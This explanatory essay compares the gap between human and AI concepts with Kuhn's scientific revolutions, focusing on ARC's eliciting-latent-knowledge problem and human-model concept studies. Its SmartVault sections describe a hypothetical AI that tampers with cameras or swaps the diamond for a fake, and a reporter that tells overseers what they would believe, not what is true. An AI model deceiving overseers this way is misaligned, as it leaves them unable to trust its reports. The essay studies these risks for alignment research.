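# Limits of Scientific Revolutions as a Model for the Gap Between Machine and Human Ontologies

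## What the comparison with scientific revolutions claims

A machine-learning model that predicts some part of the world well must hold information about it, but not necessarily in the categories people use. An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person, theory or model uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the concepts of one ontology are not simple functions of those of another. A mismatch does little harm when people only want predictions, but it becomes a problem when they want to ask the model questions, because both the questions and the answers have to be in human terms.

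AI researchers often use the history of science to explain this problem. Astronomers before and after Copernicus described the same sky in different concepts, as chemists before and after Lavoisier did with the same substances, and the later scientists somehow kept much of what the earlier ones had known. Whether that history is a good guide to machines depends on exactly what the comparison claims. Its account of machines goes back to a 2021 research report, and its account of history comes from a dispute in the philosophy of science that began in 1962.

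### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making powerful AI systems safe. The report also introduced the standard example, the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People cannot operate all the actuators, so an AI does. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

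The footage can look good even when the diamond is not safe. Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would be enough against an AI that searches over ever more sophisticated plans. They look inside the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because somebody has tampered with it, then its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. "Knowledge" here need only mean information in the predictor's internal state that its forecast depends on.

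To get at the information, ARC adds a reporter, which answers human questions using the predictor's internal state. The obvious way to train it is to reward it for matching people's answers in simple cases, where they can see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, but two very different reporters do equally well at this.

ARC analyzes the case where the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A direct translator is a reporter that maps the predictor's own conclusions into human concepts. It searches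 the points for the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers that location, and answers accordingly. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as the answer.

Training on human labels cannot favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Suppose *z* is the predictor's internal state and *o*(*z*) is the footage and actions contained in it. The direct translator computes some function *f*(*z*), and the human simulator computes *h*(*o*(*z*)), where *h* is the human way of getting from footage to belief. The training labels are also values of *h*(*o*(*z*)), because people produced them by watching footage. Where people judged correctly, *f*(*z*) equals *h*(*o*(*z*)), and both reporters get the same score. Where people made a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better.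 The direct translator gives better answers only where the footage deceives people, and nobody can supply correct labels for those cases.

The same two reporters would exist even if the predictor and the human shared every concept. Ontology becomes relevant when one tries to distinguish them. ARC first considers richer data. A human operator could plan tampering that uses, say, the ninth of a hundred software flaws, which an observer might never think of, and then label the result. But a simulator that draws the best inferences available within human concepts would find the ninth flaw too. AI assistants could help people extend their concepts, although Christiano and colleagues note that gradient descent (the automatic adjustment by which neural networks learn) may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than anything resembling science. Or people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts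 best. In the worst case, that model contains no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could then label only the footage itself.

ARC also considers a penalty on complicated reporters, which helps only if a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size, while the translator needs only the definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. The definition of "a person in the room" grows longer with each layer between the two ontologies, from rigid bodies down to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Beyond some point the simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours it. This is the main reason the size of a mismatch matters, and it suggests using the length of the shortest faithful translation as a rough measure of that size.

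ARC deliberately limits the problem to clear-cut questions, such as whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. It excludes cases where people themselves would be unsure what to say, such as when someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Even for clear-cut questions, a direct translator can exist only if there is a correct function from the predictor's variables to ours, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot state precisely what makes it correct. They suggest that both models predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so the correct translation goes from the predictor to the world and then from the world to the person. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher on whom most versions of the comparison draw, rejected the idea that a theory's ontology can match something in nature.

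### What Kuhn meant by incommensurability

In geometry, two lengths are incommensurable when no unit fits a whole number of times into both, as with the side and the diagonal of a square. Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn recalled that both had wanted to show how the meanings of words like "force", "mass" or "element" often changed along with the theory. The geometrical origin matters because incommensurable lengths can still be compared, to any number of decimal places.

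The word "planet" is an example of what he had in mind. Before Copernicus, a planet was a heavenly body that wandered against the fixed stars. There were seven: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Earth was not a planet, because it was thought to stand still at the centre. After Copernicus, a planet was a body that travels round the Sun, so the Earth became a planet, the Sun ceased to be one, and the Moon was reclassified as a satellite. "Planets orbit the Sun" is true in the new vocabulary but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, incoherent in the old one, where the Sun is itself a planet.

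Adding a second dictionary entry for "planet" would not solve this problem. Kuhn explained why with his no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in the same system can share members only if one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". Each kind carries expectations about how its members behave. An astronomer who kept both sorts of planet as kinds in a single theory would have to apply two sets of laws to the Sun, and would expect it both to circle the Earth and to stay still.

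This does less damage to communication than it may seem to. A Copernican can convey exactly which bodies Ptolemy called planets by naming the seven. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes Kuhn making nearly the same point, that one can trace the individual bodies through the Copernican revolution but not the kind *planet*. The list of seven is a very short function from one ontology to the other. It omits the reason for grouping the seven together, which matters to a historian but much less to a reporter. The reporter has to report correctly whether the diamond is in the vault, and need not convey the laws that go with the predictor's own kinds. But a list suffices only because the old planets were so few. For a kind with no fixed membership, the translator needs a rule, and nothing in Kuhn's argument limits how long the rule may be.

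*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, in which Kuhn introduced the idea in 1962, used "incommensurability" for three different things without separating them. The first is a difference in method. Rival schools disagree about which problems a theory must solve and what counts as a solution, and many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his mechanics because it did not explain why matter attracts matter. The second is a difference in perception. Kuhn held that an Aristotelian saw a heavy body kept from falling where a Newtonian sees a pendulum, and he even wrote that the two work in different worlds. The third is a difference in meaning, which prevents terms such as "planet" from being translated between theories.

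Meaning is the sense of incommensurability that matters for ELK. Disagreements over method arise among people who have to choose one theory to work in, but the vault's overseers only want true answers from the predictor and don't have to adopt its ontology. Perception is more a possible remedy than an obstacle, because the person and the predictor receive the same footage.

Kuhn came to agree that incommensurability was mainly about meaning, and he also narrowed his claim. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces the change from the broad thesis of 1962 to the position of 1983, when Kuhn held that most terms common to two rival theories keep their meaning and that translation fails "only for a small subgroup of (usually interdefined) terms". His example was the cluster of "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" in eighteenth-century chemistry, which a student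 had to learn as a whole before using any of the words. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for this cluster, but it retains much of the surrounding language, and terms outside the cluster can still be translated in the ordinary way.

Commentators dispute whether this was a retreat. Sankey thinks the local thesis was hardly visible in the original book, while McDowell replies that the book's examples make no sense on any other reading. For machines, what Kuhn intended matters less than how his late view differs from Feyerabend's. On Sankey's account, Feyerabend held that all the terms of incommensurable theories differ in meaning, including observation terms. Someone who warns that AI concepts may be "incommensurable" with ours could mean either view. Of the two, only the late Kuhn's view implies that people and machines would share a large stock of concepts from which to work towards the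 rest. Kuhn thought one did this by learning the other language instead of translating it.

In both cases, Sankey cautions that a change in what words mean does not by itself block translation, because a phrase can often express what no single word does. Translation is impossible only if one theory cannot define the other's terms at all, but problems for ELK can arise under a far weaker condition. A definition millions of clauses long would make translation possible by Sankey's standard, but would still leave the direct translator more complicated than the human simulator.

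### Where AI researchers took up the comparison

AI safety research first took up changing ontologies as a problem about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world with a better one. For example, programmers might give an agent a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping some region of space at a given temperature, which the model defines by how atoms move. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, its new ontology may not refer to atoms at all. The goal is then undefined, and the agent cannot plan until something restores the definition. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He proposed mapping the new model's states to the old model's states and evaluating the goal through that mapping,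 a method he described as ad hoc and tried only on a toy example.

A later thought experiment, the diamond maximizer, shows how badly a crisis might go. The designers want an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so they treat carbon atoms as primitive and let the agent consider only universes made of such atoms. Then evidence of nuclear and quantum effects arrives. A chemist would conclude that carbon has turned out to be whatever has six protons in its nucleus. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. The simplest remaining hypothesis that fits the data is a universe of primitive atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's sensors.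 The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imaginary outer universe. If it could revise its physics, it would avoid this mistake but face the different question of whether an atom with six protons and eight neutrons is still the carbon its designers meant.

In both stories the gap lies between an agent's earlier and later models, much as it lay between generations of physicists. In ELK it lies between a person, who keeps one ontology throughout, and a predictor, which has acquired a different one through training. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with working on the problem long before them, and regard this change as mostly one of framing. But the change matters more for the comparison with science, because a physicist who lived through the quantum revolution had used the old concepts and could say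 how the new ones related to them. De Blanc's agent could in principle do the same, since it has both models. A predictor that gradient descent has shaped from scratch may never have contained the human ontology.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) explicitly compares the gap between human and AI concepts to the gap between incommensurable theories. It argues that AI systems must share our concepts before we can hope to give them our values, and its first example comes from physics. According to the paper, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian could not have a productive conversation about "motion", though both use the word, because Aristotle's physics was meant to explain changes of quality and Newton's the mechanics of projectiles. The later Kuhn would not have accepted so strong a claim. He repeated for decades that incommensurable theories can be compared, and he had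 himself learned to make sense of Aristotle's physics.

The paper's machine examples are also a poor match for its historical ones. One is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. That classifier was wrong by anyone's standards, but Aristotle's physics was a coherent system that served its users, and ARC worries about a predictor whose categories forecast events better than ours do. Evidence that machines sometimes learn bad concepts is therefore poor evidence that they will learn good concepts that are foreign to us.

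### ARC's doubts about its own example

Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. The predictor may work at a lower level than people do, using atoms where we use rigid bodies and fluids, or vibrating strings where physicists use the particles of the standard model. It may work at a higher level, forecasting events from principles about memes and sociology without reference to what any individual wants or believes. Or the mismatch may be messy, with neither ontology a finer or coarser version of the other, and the predictor may contain little that a person would recognize as an abstraction. It might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about the world, or it might work directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy.

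ARC calls a deep change in physics the paradigm case of ontology mismatch but does not expect it to arise. In a note to the report, ARC explains that if it did, it would be one of the more manageable cases. Science is good at keeping track of how new structures implement old ones, so it would have an unusually good chance of making the discovery before gradient descent did. The right translation would also be relatively easy to pick out with suitable regularization, meaning extra penalties in training that favour one sort of reporter over another. ARC also uses a series of physical models, from rigid bodies to fields, to show how a translator might grow without limit, but it remarks that the example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only so many levels.

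ARC worries by far the most about messy mismatches. It bases this on an impression of the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognize some internal structures but could not make sense of a great deal else. ARC hedges this heavily and allows that such models might mostly use human concepts. The evidence is thin, but it shows that ARC, which gave the problem its present form, does not rest its concern on the physics analogy. ARC could therefore accept the historical argument that the passage from Newton to Einstein proves people can cross a deep gap in physics, without giving up anything it cares about.

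The "planet" case also fits badly into this scheme. Copernicus sorted Ptolemy's bodies differently rather than adding a new layer beneath them. Where two ontologies differ only in level, the coarser one survives as a summary of the finer, as "inside the vault" summarizes many facts about points in space. Kuhn's typical cases involve kinds that cut across each other at the same level, and ARC has no separate category for these. They would presumably count as messy, though the mismatch is small enough to resolve with a list of seven names. Kuhn's examples are therefore little guide to how bad a mismatch can get when there are thousands of cross-cutting kinds and nobody has named them.

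Conitzer, in a book chapter on giving instructions to a superintelligent AI, describes a difficulty that resembles these but has a different source. Such a system will probably have options that no human could have imagined, and to which our concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He can't give direct examples because he is human himself. This difficulty comes from the novelty of the cases, so it would remain even if the AI had exactly our concepts. ARC leaves such questions aside, including the one about the diamond whose atoms somebody replaces one at a time.

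### How large a mismatch to expect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known version of the pessimistic forecast in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in disaster. In item 33, he wrote that an AI does not think with the concepts we use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He gave the language model GPT-3 as an example, arguing that even if people could see past its matrices of numbers, what they found would very likely not translate into human thinking.

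Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quotes the item in full and identifies it as the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He expects that most human concepts will translate faithfully into a strong AI's ontology, and that the translations will not be very long. This expectation rests on the hypothesis that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same abstractions. The mathematics of natural latents is an attempt to make that hypothesis precise. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, and considers a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe a reasonable estimate if the hypothesis fails.

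Wentworth first tells the pessimistic story in its extreme form, in which human concepts have no faithful translation at all, but he calls this a simplification. The more realistic fear is that the translation is so long that instilling it in an AI would require very high precision. The length of the translation then measures the distance between two ontologies. ARC's argument about complicated reporters leads to the same measure, which is better than simply asking whether the ontologies are commensurable.

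Yudkowsky's reply, in the comments under Wentworth's post, is milder than item 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world are likely to match ours. He expects less agreement in concepts about possible actions, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, so an AI that has nothing like effort may lack the category, or may have several that record how far a problem yields to different methods. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction. Another participant objected that a system that predicts people well will need to represent their values fairly explicitly, reflective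 or not, because people's behaviour depends on them. Yudkowsky guesses that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether present methods can point an AI at any chosen target, even when a short translation exists.

The unsigned essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, on a University of Chicago website about existential risk, draws the line in almost the opposite place. It argues that concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs and tables, will probably stay close to ours as AI improves, since there may be no better way to predict what belongs to these kinds than by the features people already use. It considers theoretical concepts more likely to change, because physicists have replaced theirs repeatedly since the ancient Greeks, while nobody has had to replace "dog". It compares our position relative to an AI with exotic physics to that of people in the year 500 faced with a modern physicist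 and a load of electronics.

Electrons are among the safer concepts for Yudkowsky and among the doubtful ones for the essay. None of these forecasts rests on an experiment. The essay's argument has the advantage of drawing on a historical pattern, though in that pattern humans replaced their concepts with other human concepts. There is less disagreement about diamonds, cameras and rooms, which Yudkowsky and the essay both place among the concepts most likely to match. ARC's blunt questions are about these things, so the disagreement over those questions is narrower than a phrase like "utterly alien" suggests. The questions could still be hard, because a shared concept of "diamond" is of no use if training has produced a reporter that relies only on the footage.

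### When a historical case carries over

Selected examples from history can support either forecast. Astronomers learned to read Ptolemy, but Joseph Priestley, who had isolated the gas that Lavoisier named oxygen, believed in phlogiston until he died. A historical success or failure carries over to neural networks only if the mechanism that produced it also operates between a person and a model. That mechanism may be absent even when the situations look alike.

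The condition limits what both pessimists and optimists can argue. In Kuhn's account, allegiance was part of what divided rival schools. He compared a change of paradigm to a conversion, and described each side as judging by its own standards. The vault's predictor has no school to defend and no reputation to lose, so pessimists cannot use Priestley's stubbornness as evidence about it. Yudkowsky grants in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is roughly what science has usually had. If past successes depended on retries, optimists can use them as evidence only for situations that allow retries. Matching Ptolemy's planets to a Copernican's list was also easy because the same seven bodies were still in the sky for anyone to point at.

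## Shared perception as a way to fix what words refer to

Rival scientists could usually point at the same thing, even when they had different names for it. Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned brightly, and he called it dephlogisticated air because he thought it was ordinary air without its phlogiston. Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and considered it an element. Either man could hand the other a jar of the gas, so each knew which gas the other's word referred to without accepting the other's chemistry.

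McAllister (2026), in *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, argues that this ability lets natural scientists replace a whole ontology without losing their subject. Investigators may observe an effect and learn to reproduce it decades before they can explain it. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. André-Marie Ampère soon explained the effect by a law of force, and Michael Faraday later explained it by fields, but it became a settled part of electromagnetic theory only in the 1880s. The needle moved the same way throughout. Physicians likewise kept tracking the same diseases by their symptoms and patterns of infection while their explanation changed from bad air to germs.

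### Reference without a correct description

The causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, explains why pointing can work even when the accompanying description is wrong. On this theory, people introduce a word for a natural kind using samples, and the word then refers to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature. The description only directs attention to the samples, so it can be false. On this view, when chemists concluded that carbon is the element with six protons in each atom, they improved their account of the substance the word had referred to all along.

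McDowell relates that many philosophers took this as a refutation of incommensurability, because two theories can contradict each other about a substance if their words both refer to it. Kuhn called the causal analysis "a great advance" and agreed that it helps to trace what continues from one theory to the next. But he did not think it removed the difficulty, because the expectations attached to two kind terms can still conflict over the same sample. Sankey replies that shared reference is enough for comparing theories, even if the words' meanings differ. Shared reference would also solve much of ELK, which mainly requires that the reporter's word "diamond" refer to diamonds.

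But pointing at a sample does not by itself settle which of its properties a word refers to. The sample in Priestley's jar was a gas, was transparent and fed flames. The speakers' intentions have to settle the reference, and speakers mean to name the underlying substance, whatever it is, rather than its appearance. A reporter in training receives labels without any such intention, and the label "the diamond is there" fits the picture on the screen as well as it fits the diamond. The labels therefore don't determine whether the reporter becomes a direct translator or a human simulator. The history of chemistry gives little help with this ambiguity because both chemists assumed they were naming what was in the jar.

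### Whether rivals see the same thing

Pointing also seems to require that two people who look in the same direction perceive the same thing. N. R. Hanson cast doubt on this in 1958 when he called seeing "a 'theory-laden' undertaking", and Kuhn added in 1962 that what people see depends partly on what experience has taught them to see. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis (TDOT)* explains that both were attacking the idea that science rests on raw sense data, such as "red here now". In one of Kuhn's examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claude Berthollet saw a chemical compound with variable proportions where Joseph Proust saw only a physical mixture. Yet both chemists could have pointed at the same flask. McAllister accepts that observation needs concepts, but the concepts needed to find a phenomenon again mostly involve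 skill and measurement, and need not include an explanation of it.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland disagreed about how much theory shapes perception. Churchland held that theory shapes it deeply, while Fodor held that vision is a module, a self-contained system that higher-level beliefs cannot influence. Fodor pointed to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have just measured them.

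Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (2001), agree with Fodor about the illusion but think he was wrong about perception in general. In a 1935 experiment, almost everyone who had first seen a clear drawing of either an old or a young woman then saw that same woman in an ambiguous drawing. In another experiment, a series of animal pictures changed how people saw a figure that could be a rat or a man, although none of the pictures showed a rat. First-year students who watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall tended to report the result they had expected. The evidence in all these cases was ambiguous, poor or hard to judge, and Brewer and Lambert conclude that theory strongly influences perception only under such conditions.

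Their historical cases fit the same pattern. For fifty years after Galileo first saw Saturn through a weak telescope, astronomers drew it with moons or handles but never with rings. In 1903 the French physicist Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging small changes in a spark. About a hundred scientists published on the rays' properties before a visitor disturbed the apparatus and found that Blondlot's observers still reported seeing them. Strong evidence prevails over expectation. Tycho Brahe saw a new star in 1572 although Aristotelian theory ruled one out, and a physicist's theory is unlikely to change how a needle looks when it rests on the 10 of a clear scale.

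Much of science now depends on instrument readings. *Top down and bottom up influences on observation* (Brewer and Loschky, 2005) reports that Fodor came to hold that the data that constrain science are often not perceptual. Instruments embody theories too, but these can be independent of the theory under test. Franklin, in an article on theory-laden experiments, gives a constant-volume gas thermometer as an example. He also points out that Kuhn's account requires anomalies, results that don't fit the accepted theory, and there could be none if that theory dictated every result.

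People can therefore still use pointing to fix what most words refer to, despite the objection from theory-laden perception. The vault is difficult because tampering can mislead people even when the evidence is clear enough that their expectations don't distort what they see. Footage of a fake diamond can be sharp, and every overseer may agree about what it shows.

### What reaches a model

How much a model shares with human perception depends on its inputs. A vision model can receive the same photograph that a person sees. A language model trained only on text receives words that people wrote, often after looking at what they were describing. A protein model receives strings of letters that stand for amino acids. A biologist can read the same letters but does not perceive in them the regularities the model has learned.

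Humans and machines can perceive the same image differently. *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (University of Auckland, 2026) reports that in clinical vision tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognizing objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. This is a problem for the comparison with scientific revolutions, because human observers agree best when reading dials, and reading a dial is similar to judging a length against a scale.

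### The odd-one-out experiment

Psychologists can compare how two subjects group objects without relying on either subject's definitions. They present three objects and ask which one fits least with the others. *VICE* (2022), which describes a method for analysing the answers, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The experimenters do not say in what respect the objects should fit, so the third object supplies the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) notes that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

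To analyse the choices, researchers give each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dimensions. The similarity *S* of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the products of their weights. For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that the subject picks *k* as the odd one out is

P(*k*) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)).

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "man-made" and "brightly coloured". The suit has weights 1.5 and 0, the car 1.5 and 0.5, and the flamingo 0 and 2. The similarity of suit and car is then 1.5 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.25. For suit and flamingo it is 0, and for car and flamingo it is 1. The exponentials of these similarities are 9.49, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 13.21. The subject therefore picks the flamingo with probability 9.49/13.21, or about 72 per cent, the suit with about 21 per cent and the car with about 8 per cent.

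In a real study, researchers know only the choices and search for a small set of dimensions that predicts them. They then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it. Because the choices depend only on the similarities, two subjects can make the same choices for different reasons. Someone who grouped the suit with the car because both are expensive could arrive at the same 2.25.

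### Where human and model judgments agree

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. They took 4.7 million human judgments and gave the same triplets to two models, ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received images. They extracted 66 dimensions from each of the three sets of judgments. The human dimensions predicted held-out human choices 64.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and inconsistency in people's choices limits accuracy to about 67.2 per cent.

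Of the 66 dimensions in each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. Like people, both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but neither had the human dimensions for red, white and black. Some of the differences cut across human categories, as Kuhn's examples do. One Gemini dimension, which Du and colleagues label "insect-related", merged the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things. But these mismatches are small when measured by translation length, since people can describe that merger in a few words and could easily label at least 57 of the 66 dimensions in either model.

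*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the human judgments with choices derived from the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55. The network relied more than people did on visual properties and less on what the objects were. In Du and colleagues' comparison, people used visual information more than the models did. Models thus do not all differ from people in the same direction, and the direction seems to depend partly on what they learned from. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets on which the network and people made the same choice using different dimensions, which an overseer who checked only the choices would not have noticed. The network's "animal" dimension gave high weights to cages and mesh, much as the wolf classifier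 had relied on snow.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, separated three kinds of distinction: broad ones between very different things, fine ones within a category, and the boundaries between categories. They fitted a "teacher" model to human choices, then fine-tuned vision models on the teacher's similarity judgments. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the vision models agreed with people, and the level of agreement among people for comparison.

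| Distinction (Muttenthaler and colleagues) | Among people | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Fine | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Category boundary | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 |

Models can score higher than people because the test counts the majority's choice as correct. Before fine-tuning, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture; afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much later model than the one Du and colleagues tested, performed about as well as the better vision models, or slightly above them, but clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning also improved 32 of 40 results on tests that required classifying images from a single example of each class. This suggests that the human groupings capture something useful about the images,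 but it does not show that human answers can correct a model where people are mistaken.

Language models, too, match human categories better in what belongs to each category than in how it is organized. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. It grouped the items by the models' internal representations and scored how well the groups matched human categories, with 0 meaning chance and 1 a perfect match. The average score was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. But for most models, the correlation with human ratings of typicality, by which a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, was below 0.2.

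Part of that gap may come from how it was measured. Shani and colleagues measured typicality by the distance between representations, but Du and colleagues found that one vision-language model's similarities matched human ones better when they were based on its choices (0.70) than on such distances (0.42). The type of question also matters. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities based on a model's judgments about the features of objects accounted for 78 per cent of the variance in similarities based on human triplet choices, while the model's direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14 per cent. Although the model is old, this result is a reason to treat a poor answer to one kind of question as weak evidence that the information is missing.

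Human concepts that depend on having a body are harder for models to match. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. It tested whether each of four models agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. On non-sensorimotor properties such as emotional arousal, the models showed no detectable shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action. Models trained on images as well as text did better on visual properties.

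### From everyday objects to things nobody perceives

The odd-one-out studies support the milder forecasts about concepts like "diamond" and "camera". They provide much less evidence about concepts that people lack, because the experimenters chose objects that people already use and name. A model could reproduce every human judgment about the 1,854 objects and still use thousands of other features to predict how a camera might fail. The triplets would not reveal those features, because the features don't affect any of the choices.

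It is also unclear why the agreement arises. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) places Du and colleagues' results within a wider pattern of similarity among models, brains and human judgments. If the structure of the world produces this pattern, something like it might extend to things no human perceives. But language models learn from human writing and may have inherited human categories from it. The vision models provide some evidence that inheritance is not the whole explanation. On broad distinctions, the judgments of DINOv2, which was trained on images without human labels, matched people's on 57.4 per cent of triplets, compared with 36.1 per cent for a classifier trained on labels. However, the test images showed things people can recognize, and there is no comparable set of human perceptions against which to test a protein model.

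Measurement can extend pointing to things nobody perceives. No one sees a protein bind to a metal ion, but a laboratory can determine which proteins do so, and researchers can then look for a feature in the model that is active for those proteins and no others. They are pointing with an instrument, as physicists did with Ørsted's needle. This works only for properties that some instrument can detect and for which people have recorded the results. It also works less well for human affairs. McAllister observes that washing becomes a purification ritual only within a practice that gives it that meaning, so a physical description is not enough to identify one. Similarly, a sensor can track a diamond as it leaves the vault, but whether the diamond was stolen depends on who owns it and who had permission to take it. Pointing is therefore better for fixing the meaning of "the diamond is on the pedestal"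 than of "someone has stolen the diamond".

Several instruments can fix what a label refers to better than one can. *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), a draft chapter on empiricism, treats experience as a continuous process with no sharp boundary between what is experienced and what is not. On this view, the vault's camera is one stage in a chain that runs from the diamond through the lens and the screen to somebody's belief, and a label could refer to any stage. A scale under the pedestal starts a second chain that shares the diamond with the first but not the screen. If people apply the label only when both instruments agree, a reporter that relies on the picture alone will make mistakes in training whenever the two disagree. Scientists have often used this method to tell real effects from instrument faults.

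The method depends on the instruments failing independently. A planet's light does not depend on what astronomers want to see, but the vault's AI selects its plans by how people would rate the footage. If people also use the scale to rate plans, the search will favour plans that produce good readings on both instruments, including any that falsify both readings. An inspection whose result is never used in the rating would be closer to Ørsted's needle, though it would detect only tampering that leaves evidence an inspector can find.

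## Bilingual speakers and two-way correction

An inspector can check whether the diamond is still in the vault, but often cannot tell how a thief got past the door, and it helps to have someone to ask. Scientists who disagreed about a theory could question each other, and historians have learned to read theories whose last supporters died centuries ago. In both cases somebody had to master two vocabularies. Language models learn from human writing and already use our vocabulary fluently, so mastering both vocabularies seems to be the easiest of the historical methods to apply to machines.

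### Learning a language without translating it

In the postscript to the 1970 edition of *Structure*, Kuhn advised rival scientists to recognize that they belonged to different language communities and then to become translators. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, describes how Kuhn later changed his mind. By the time of *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he held that a historian who makes sense of an old text has learned its language, and that people can learn a language without being able to translate it into their own. Parts of Aristotle could therefore be intelligible even if they were untranslatable.

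The distinction depends on a strict idea of translation. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn treats translation as the almost mechanical use of a manual that gives, for each string of words and each context, a string in the other language that can replace it without changing whether the statement is true. He denies that such a manual always exists, but he accepts that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything said in another. One of his examples is Max Planck's early work on radiation. Before 1907 Planck wrote of an "energy element", which later physicists naturally read as an indivisible quantum of energy. Planck meant only a mental subdivision of a continuous range, and a body's energy could lie anywhere in that range. Some of his passages make no sense with the modern meaning. Kuhn treated such nonsense as a sign that the reader had misread, and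 used it to find the words whose meaning had changed.

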